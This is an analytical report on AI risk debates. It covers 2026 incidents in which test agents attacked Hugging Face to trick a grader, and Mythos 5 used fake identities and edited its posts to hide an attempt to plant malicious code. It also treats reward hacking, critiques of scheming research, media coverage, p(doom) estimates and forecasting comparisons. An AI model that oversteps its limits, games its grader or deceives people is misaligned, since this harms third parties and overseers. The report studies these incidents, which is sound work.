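METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the grader worked so that they could trick it. Its evidence comes from the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned access to the grader or information about it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 mentioned gaining generally useful infrastructure or credentials. Another AI system classified the reasoning, and METR did not have time to check the results closely. Fortune (2026) reports a similar view of the motive from Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis and came away thinking that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

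The 66 agents are the most relevant to the argument about power-seeking. As instrumental convergence predicts, they sought access and resources to achieve another goal, passing a test. But they showed little of the self-preservation it also predicts. Several agreed to ruin their own chances, or to risk a crash that would end their run, so that others could learn about the grader. One wrote that it "should obey collective". A human hacker might refuse such a request. Because agents like these may accept it, a group of them could be more persistent than its individual members.

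Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this seldom stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. A few refused. In one exchange, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), although both were using a computer that agents had already hacked. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents tried to.

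### The British tests

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
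|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

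The 21% figure for Mythos 5 (nine runs out of 43) is not a reliable rate because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. Even if each of their 44 runs had carried a 5% risk, the chance of seeing no incidents would have been about one in ten. A second testing organisation disclosed more cases involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the day AISI published its findings, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

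### Misaligned systems or badly run tests?

These incidents can be read as AI systems now overstepping their limits without anyone asking them to, or as the predictable result of two organisations running hacking tests carelessly. The security expert Bruce Schneier's term "genie behavior", from *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), fits both readings. It refers to the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

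Much evidence supports the second reading. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and the internet in late May, six weeks before the attack. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating the same way. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the people on call decided they did not need to stop the run. In early July the agents overloaded the internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the service, unintentionally erasing the message board, and restarted the tests. The company calculates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had set up some tasks wrongly, so that they seemed impossible without going beyond the rules. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone.

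Better instructions and surrounding software also seem to make a large difference. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with those it uses for its models in ChatGPT, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI produced this figure itself, using a test it designed after it knew what had gone wrong, but a reduction that large is hard to dismiss.

However, careless testing doesn't explain why the agents tried to do damage as well as it explains why they could. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI found that complex cheating and forbidden communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. Training had reinforced some of that cheating by rewarding it. This was certainly an engineering mistake, but researchers who worry about misalignment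 expect it to arise in this way, when developers reward behavior they didn't intend and the model learns it.

The two readings therefore differ mainly on whether developers can find and correct such mistakes before a more capable system does serious harm. OpenAI's results suggest that developers can correct this one. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will be enough as agents become more capable. The rising rates of cheating in OpenAI's training run show that it is unsafe to assume, as El Louadi claimed in 2025, that standard techniques are cutting catastrophic failure rates by orders of magnitude every year.

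### Lessons from ape language

Scientists have been too quick to see human abilities in other creatures before. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many people thought a breakthrough was near. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and statistically analysed everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. In one "sentence" of sixteen signs, Nim was only begging for an orange. Terrace also found that the trainers had been giving Nim cues without realising it.

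Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that many studies of scheming repeat these mistakes. They say the studies rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in language suited to people. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to him by claiming to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing. In a well-known experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had written the scenario so that the model had no other way to reach its goal.

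The 2026 reports largely address the complaint about anecdotes. AISI gives the total number of runs, and METR's transcripts cover the great majority of the agents that used the message board. METR's individual examples are less reliable, because there was more material than people could read and METR had to use AI systems to find them.

The reports are weaker on control conditions. OpenAI's comparison with its ChatGPT settings is a control, and another of its findings comes close to being one. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, although these made up only 22% of the benchmark. This suggests that being unable to solve a task encouraged the behaviour, but nobody tested otherwise identical agents on solvable tasks. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough inquiry would involve rerunning the models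 in similar situations and retraining them without parts of their data. METR could not rerun the main model in this case because OpenAI had shut it down.

The complaint about contrived scenarios applies only in part. Nobody designed the July test to tempt agents into attacking Hugging Face, and the servers were real. But an impossible task has much the same effect as the blackmail scenario, since it leaves no honest way to succeed. OpenAI has a fairly specific theory of the behavior, reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. The theory predicts that cheating will be most common where honest work fails, which matches the 93%, and it does not require the models to have a hidden wish for power.

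The language has improved least. METR writes that agents "expressed great excitement" and showed "peer altruism". The agents did produce words of that kind, but a model trained on human writing might do so whenever its situation resembles that of a team of hackers. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor, whose behaviour as a gangster on stage does not predict what he will do at home. The broken servers are real either way, but predictions about other settings depend on whether the models were playing a part. If the hacking test suggested that part to them, they might behave well when running a company's payroll. AISI likewise could not establish when Mythos 5 treated its targets as real and when as part of a fictional exercise.

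### Are AI systems improving themselves?

El Louadi supports his claim about self-improvement with two charts. One shows AI progress since 2012 as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. But he calculated the line from growth in computing power and a standard formula that links computing power to performance, so it would be smooth even if AI systems had begun to speed up their own development. The other chart compares rising research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. No model can score more than 100%, so the gains must shrink as scores get close to that limit.

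His better point is that human researchers came up with every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025. Recursive self-improvement would need AI systems that can do such research themselves and judge the results well.

METR's own investigation is a small example of how capable AI systems had become by August 2026. Its researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse the transcripts, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and METR thinks the work would have been completely infeasible in the time without them. They also overlooked a large part of the data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it on purpose, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that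 had taken part in the attack.

The agents on the message board showed similar strengths and weaknesses in their research. They built working tools in hours, then announced patterns in the system's crashes that soon turned out to be wrong. In both cases AI sped up research, but people or later evidence corrected its judgement. Faster research does not necessarily create a feedback loop, because the gains may not keep up with the growing difficulty of the problems. The September statement by OpenAI's chief scientist about recursive self-improvement is a forecast based on internal results that outsiders cannot check.

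### Could they have kept control?

There is least evidence on whether AI systems could keep control once people tried to take it back. The International AI Safety Report 2026 judged that systems were not yet capable enough for a loss of control, but it came out before the summer's incidents. OpenAI's account of the incident describes the company's models as reaching "a level of capability that could allow for real loss of control" and calls the incident a "warning shot".

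The events of July 2026 were not a loss of control under the safety report's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs. The attack then faded, and on July 13 Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Some of them wrote that they would wait for access to return, and another posted on the message board that its credentials no longer worked. At OpenAI, agents continued until July 19, when an alert led staff to begin stopping the tests. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Both cases look like mere "deviations" on Stix and her colleagues' scale.

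These incidents are weaker evidence that people could stop a system that was trying to survive. The agents were trying to pass a test, and most of them made little effort to hide from humans. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also took about eight weeks after the first signs in late May to respond effectively, even though the agents were not trying to hide from its staff. This counts against the checkpoints argument, because the checkpoints existed and people noticed several of the warnings but did not recognise what they meant.

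| Premise | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unobserved in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems are capable enough to gain power | Agents found unknown security flaws and broke into a real company | They misread the grader and wasted days on a needless attack | Better-than-human ability at everything a takeover would need |
| They understand their situation and plan around it | Agents discussed how graders would read their records, and some faked results | Some of their central beliefs were wrong, and they may have been playing a role | Plans that reach beyond the test |
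| They seek power that nobody meant them to have | Agents collected credentials and access; Mythos 5 used fake identities | Many tasks were impossible, and OpenAI reports a 100-fold drop under ChatGPT's settings | Power as a lasting goal |
| They improve themselves at a growing rate | AI agents made METR's analysis far faster | The same agents made errors that careful people would have avoided | A loop in which each generation speeds up the next enough to keep going |
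| People fail to stop them | OpenAI missed or misjudged warnings for about eight weeks | People ended both incidents, and AISI needed only about an hour | A system that resists a determined attempt to shut it down |
| The result is catastrophic | Agents reached sensitive systems at two companies | AISI found no real-world harm from its runs, and OpenAI's customer data was unaffected | Deaths, or permanent loss of control |

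## Are the warnings sensationalised?

The dispute about extinction reached the general public two months after the attack on Hugging Face. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of his thread. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He hoped American labs would agree on a slower pace, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the thread had over 150 million views.

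Coxon's most quoted sentence describes what other people believe "could" happen, without indicating how likely they think it is. Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Their colleague Samuel Marks said that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Anthropic declined to comment. In August the company had assessed the risk from its own models as low, but with less confidence than before.

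On September 9 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god", according to an essay in *Prospect*. Hinton has also said that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. The two remarks are compatible, since a guess can be reasonable when nobody has anything better. But a viewer who hears only the first remark, from a Nobel laureate, may mistake the number for a scientific finding.

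### What the headlines changed

Neither Coxon nor Hubinger claimed that existing systems could kill everyone. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. International Business Times included the remark in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, whose full headline ends "All by 2030". The headline is close to what Coxon wrote, but it doesn't mention that the danger depends on systems nobody has built yet.

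The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mistakenly combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and credited both to a single "whistleblower". It reported a chance of more than 10% that everyone will be dead by the next football World Cup, which shortened Hubinger's ten years to less than four. If the risk were constant over time, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% over the first four.

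Tom's Hardware did better. Its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, kept both the number and the ten years, although the line below it compared the odds with the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. Axios understated the claim by writing that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which could also describe a chance of one in a billion.

In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) worries about people repeating Coxon's "could" as if it were a predicted date. He points out that saying everyone will die by 2030 is a much larger claim than saying dangerous capabilities will exist by then, because it also requires someone to deploy them and the safeguards to fail.

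Some of the drama came from the people giving the warnings. "Gambling with our lives" is Coxon's own phrase. He also told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that his colleagues considered the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". By contrast, the blogger Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, criticised Hubinger's post for reading as if he were sharing a fun fact.

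### Vermeer's "prophecies"

In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, objected that media and audiences treat such numbers as quantitative forecasts by qualified experts. He said they are "better understood as prophecies", because every one depends on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would lead to extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, arguing that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

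"Prophecy" fairly describes Hubinger's post, which gives a number without showing how he got it. It fits Carlsmith's estimate less well, because he published every premise and its probability so that others could challenge them. Some of the assumptions are also partly testable. The incidents of 2026 provided evidence on whether agents seek access nobody gave them and whether staff notice, but they could not show whether anyone could stop a superintelligence.

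Vermeer's criticism also applies to confident reassurance. The Los Angeles Times column that quotes him says flatly that AI is not poised to wipe out humanity. It adds that the RAND team thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out, which goes further than the team's conclusion that it could not rule them out.

### Is it marketing?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies benefit from talk of doom because it makes their products seem powerful. In an essay for the news site Zeteo, the technology critic Paris Marx compared the ten-year warning to the plot of a science fiction film and described it as something that parts of the industry "want us to believe". According to Wennerberg, Marx has also argued that such stories make the companies' products look more capable and their ordinary harms look smaller. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on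 AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, suspects that these scenarios help the leading labs recruit certain kinds of people, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*.

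The essay in Prospect argues more broadly that the industry has taught the public to see its staff as uniquely gifted, and that its optimists and pessimists both advertise the technology's awesome power. In the same essay, the linguist Emily Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks reporters accept what insiders tell them and treat outside critics as mere sceptics.

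Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, replied: "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." Politicians responded to the warnings by calling for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, when both companies need to grow fast to justify their valuations. The newsletter also noted that speaking out can benefit the whistleblower, who may get podcast appearances, a book deal or a job at a campaign group.

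The history of the warnings also suggests that marketing isn't the main explanation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, years before anyone sold a chatbot like Claude. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think extinction is the most likely outcome, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which sells no AI. Coxon had left the industry and suggested a ban that would hurt both of his former employers. Commercial interest could still help explain why some companies repeat the warnings and when their executives choose to do so.

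Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company's business and risks to people who might buy its shares, is more ambiguous evidence. In September Reuters and the Financial Times reported that a leaked copy warned of "existential risks to humanity". Companies usually list dangers in a prospectus because investors may sue if they later find that one was concealed, so the warning looks more like protection against liability than a sales pitch. The Los Angeles Times column considers this explanation too, but also suggests "doom-bragging", or an attempt to distract from an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Anthropic has not explained the passage. The warning also does not show that the company thinks extinction is likely, since a cautious lawyer would list even remote dangers.

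Someone's motive for making a claim affects how much evidence their word provides, but not whether the claim is true. Suppose that one roof in 20 needs replacing, and that an honest roofer recommends a new roof for 90% of the bad ones and, by mistake, for 10% of the sound ones. If he recommends one for your house, the chance that you need it rises from 5% to about 32%. If you then learn that he recommends a new roof to everyone, his advice is not evidence either way, and the chance returns to 5%, not to zero. You would have to inspect the roof to find out more.

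Proof that Anthropic's staff had a financial motive would be a reason to ignore their testimony, but it would not weaken the arguments about alignment or the records of the July attack. Sceptics can have motives too. An engineer who wants to keep a well-paid job has a reason to believe that the work is safe, and Marx has a book to sell, as does Soares.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Early AI researchers were indeed far too optimistic in expecting machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades. But outsiders have also underestimated progress. AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than ten years earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021.

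Insiders know more than most people about what unreleased models can do, but they have no special knowledge of how governments would react or how hard it is to spread a disease. Both matter for a claim about extinction. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a dangerous virus takes the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that one misplaced part can ruin everything. Bender is therefore right that the question needs several kinds of expertise, even if every insider is sincere.

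### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

The editors of *Nature* made the best-known version of this argument in 2023, when they urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to answer it. In the September dispute, critics said the attention should go to harms such as job losses, pollution from data centres, stolen intellectual property and the growing power of a few companies.

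If the public can only worry so much, people who read about extinction should worry less about these other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts differed more in content than in tone.

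Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
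|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
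| Immediate harm is likely | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven results for immediate harms are increases, although only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold. This drop fits the distraction argument, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The figures for that experiment imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so the headlines could still have caused a small drop. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

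This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or jobs. It is weaker evidence about months of coverage, because participants answered shortly after reading. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments also leave open whether the warnings affect political agendas, funding and the attention of regulators. A survey participant can raise every rating at once, but a parliament or grant committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on discrimination in hiring.

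Swoboda and colleagues examined that institutional version of the argument and found its causal claims unsupported. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of existential risk was spreading. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both trends more simply. More investment could also fund work on both present and future harms. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so a critic who distrusts motives might discount their conclusion. A better challenge would compare budgets, bills and staff before and after the warnings became prominent.

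The two concerns sometimes lead to the same demand. A pause in building data centres would please both people who fear superintelligence and neighbours worried about pollution. Even if the warnings do distract regulators, that has no bearing on how large the risk is, because accurate warnings can be distracting too.

### Does a vivid story persuade more than evidence?

Warnings about extinction were not new in September 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been saying much the same thing as Coxon without getting anything like the same response. Coxon's resignation made a better story than another paper on alignment would have. But the public had also just learned about the July attack, so part of the reaction may have been to new evidence.

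Kestin and Soares (2026) studied how such a message changes minds in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a Harvard survey from March 2026. They questioned people at an event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the arguments and some objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Around 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded.

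| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| All, including one person with no familiarity | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The average answer rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people did not change their answer. The median jumped 20 points, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, mostly because the answers offered were wide ranges. The decline among experts comes from two people.

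The audience was not typical of the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, so people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, although they answered anonymously.

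A vivid talk may explain the pattern among newcomers, but so may good arguments that they were hearing for the first time and the experts already knew. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But a listener swayed by a good story would feel more confident too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to present the same arguments dramatically to one randomly chosen group and dryly to another, then survey both again weeks later.

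Other research suggests that warnings of extinction are not especially persuasive. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that such warnings had not mobilised the public for long, while nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health raised more concern. Coxon's thread, posted ten months later, shows that an extinction warning can attract enormous attention, but it is unclear whether that attention will last.

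The Harvard audience gave much higher estimates than AI researchers do. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and an average of 16.2% on a similar question that did not assume unimpeded development. We cannot infer from these estimates how many of them count extinction among their main worries, because a researcher can give it a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that the most pressing current risk is corporations using AI unethically, and another that the biggest risk is people ruling out a catastrophe as impossible. So if few researchers in a survey name extinction as a main worry, the others may still consider it more than negligible.

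## Are these predictions less reasonable than forecasts of asteroids, earthquakes or wars?

The parity argument is a reply to Michael Vermeer's complaint that the numbers given for the risk of extinction from AI are prophecies. Nobody controls asteroids, earthquakes or the decisions of foreign governments, and nobody knows for certain what will come of them. People still accept forecasts about all three, and governments spend money because of them. It therefore seems unfair to dismiss a forecast about a rogue general intelligence just because it is uncertain.

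The argument is right about uncertainty. Demanding certainty would rule out weather forecasts as well as estimates of p(doom). But being uncertain like other forecasts doesn't give forecasts about AI as much support. Nor does a shared lack of control make events equally predictable. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead without any control over them, while a married couple has a great deal of control over whether they divorce, and neither of them may expect it. To compare the forecasts, we have to look at how people arrive at them.

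### Past cases, theory and judgement

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only about three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. She can count past cases, deduce the number from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk by counting past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, suggest that the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer uses. That is accurate enough for an insurance company.

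Their example of a theory comes from a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes works out that a thief is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six plaster busts. He puts the chance of catching the thief that night at exactly two-thirds. He needs no statistics on burglars, because his theory predicts the thief's behaviour and leaves only the jewel's location unknown. If the theory were wrong and the thief had left town, the estimate would be worthless.

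Without enough cases or a good theory, the forecaster has to guess. Narayanan and Kapoor call such guesses "feelings dressed up as numbers" and say this describes every existing estimate of extinction by AI. They accept in principle that a unique event can be given a probability, but they argue that nobody has given good grounds for any particular figure and conclude that governments should not rely on one.

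Judgement can be useful even when the person making it can't explain it. An experienced doctor may be unable to say why a patient looks seriously ill, but her judgement draws on some knowledge of physiology and on hundreds of past patients, and she usually finds out within days whether she was right. A forecaster of rogue AI has had no such practice.

### Asteroids

Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as the exception among threats to humanity, the one for which people can calculate a probability. Small asteroids hit the atmosphere all the time and make fireballs that instruments can record. *Small Near-Earth Asteroids as a Source of Meteorites* (2015) gives a formula that fits these records:

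N = 3.7 × E^(−0.9)

N is the number of impacts a year with an energy of at least E kilotons of TNT. The formula gives 3.7 impacts a year of at least one kiloton and about one every two years of at least 10 kilotons. Each tenfold rise in energy makes impacts about eight times rarer. If the pattern continues, an impact of at least 10,000 kilotons should happen about once in 1,100 years. Nobody has watched the sky for long enough to count such impacts, so this figure is an extrapolation.

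Extrapolation is risky because a small error in the exponent causes a larger error in the estimate the further the formula is extended. If the true exponent were 0.8 or 1.0, the estimate for 10,000 kilotons would be wrong by a factor of 2.5. For 100 million kilotons, roughly the energy of an asteroid a kilometre wide, it would be wrong by a factor of six. The exponent is also uncertain. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) found that fireballs follow this type of formula over about a thousandfold range of energy, but with large uncertainty.

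In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal shows how the same method can go badly wrong for terrorism. Researchers had collected the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a similar pattern. Extending the line to the whole human population, titotal got a three-in-a-billion chance of a terrorist attack causing extinction in the next 50 years, but advises readers not to take this estimate very seriously. The data covered three orders of magnitude, and the extension added seven more. If the line curved down only slightly, the result would be at least a thousand times lower. The slope had also changed a lot during the 50 years, and future weapons could change it again.

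Asteroid researchers do better because they do not depend on extrapolation alone. They can count asteroids through telescopes and use the theory of gravity to calculate their paths. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of five million asteroids on realistic orbits over 150 years. Three of them hit the Earth, a rate of four hits per billion asteroids per year. Astronomers think that about 22,800 real asteroids at least 140 metres wide come near the Earth, so one of them should hit it about every 11,000 years.

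Three hits is a small number to base a rate on. Two hits would have given a rate of one impact in about 17,000 years, and four would have given one in about 8,000. But other methods give similar results. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroid population, puts the average interval at 19,000 to 24,000 years. Nugent and colleagues list eight estimates made since 1941, which range from one impact in 2,000 years to one in 100,000. They argue that because these estimates have roughly agreed even as astronomers found more and more asteroids, a large hidden population on unusual orbits is unlikely. They make an exception for objects from outside the solar system, of which astronomers knew only two at the time.

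Even estimates of asteroid impacts have an unexplained discrepancy. Records of fireballs suggest that an asteroid at least 10 metres wide hits the Earth about every ten years, while *NEOMOD 3* gives a rate about four times lower. *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025) confirmed the discrepancy but found no evidence for one possible explanation, that the Earth's gravity had torn larger asteroids apart in roughly the last 10,000 years and produced extra fragments that surveys underestimate. Researchers know about the discrepancy only because they can estimate the same rate in two independent ways, whereas no second method exists for checking an estimate of extinction by AI.

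The chance that an asteroid kills most people is harder to estimate than the chance that it hits. Researchers use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust an impact would throw up and whether it would ruin harvests around the world, but they have no large modern impact to check their models against. People might also prevent the impact. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid's moon about 150 metres wide and shortened the moon's orbit by 33 minutes. titotal points out that nobody can reliably estimate whether humanity could deflect an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Asteroid forecasts also need judgement when they depend on what people would do.

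### The asteroid that reached 3%

A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and there was a chance it would hit the Earth on December 22, 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observatories and orbit modellers, issues a notice when an asteroid wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact. According to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), the chance was 1.2% on January 27, 2025, 3.1% on February 18 and 0.004% five days later.

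An asteroid's estimated chance of impact usually rises and then collapses, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains. If the first observations leave 1,000 equally likely places where the asteroid could be on the possible impact date, and the Earth covers 12 of them, the chance of impact is 1.2%. If better observations then rule out 613 places, all of them misses, the Earth covers 12 of the remaining 387. The chance rises to 3.1% even though the asteroid has not changed course. The next observations will probably rule out an impact, but for about three in every hundred asteroids that reach this stage, they will show that the asteroid is going to hit.

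So the later drop in the estimate does not show that 3.1% was a mistake. The asteroid's course was nearly fixed all along, and the figure reflected how little astronomers knew about it. In February 2026 they found the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that the new observations ruled out a lunar impact, which until then had an estimated 4% chance. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the observations also ruled out any impact on the Earth for at least a century.

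Unlike someone revising her p(doom), the astronomers knew which observations would reduce their uncertainty and agreed on how to turn them into a probability. The highest figure from ESA, the European Space Agency, was 2.8%, close to the 3.1% that IAWN reported. Joseph Carlsmith and Nate Soares both knew the arguments about power-seeking AI very well, but arrived at 5% and at least 77% respectively.

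### Earthquakes

In the 1940s the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found a simple relation between how strong earthquakes are and how often they happen:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M in a region. The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1, so each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. A region with 100 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in a century should have about ten of magnitude 6 or more and one of magnitude 7 or more.

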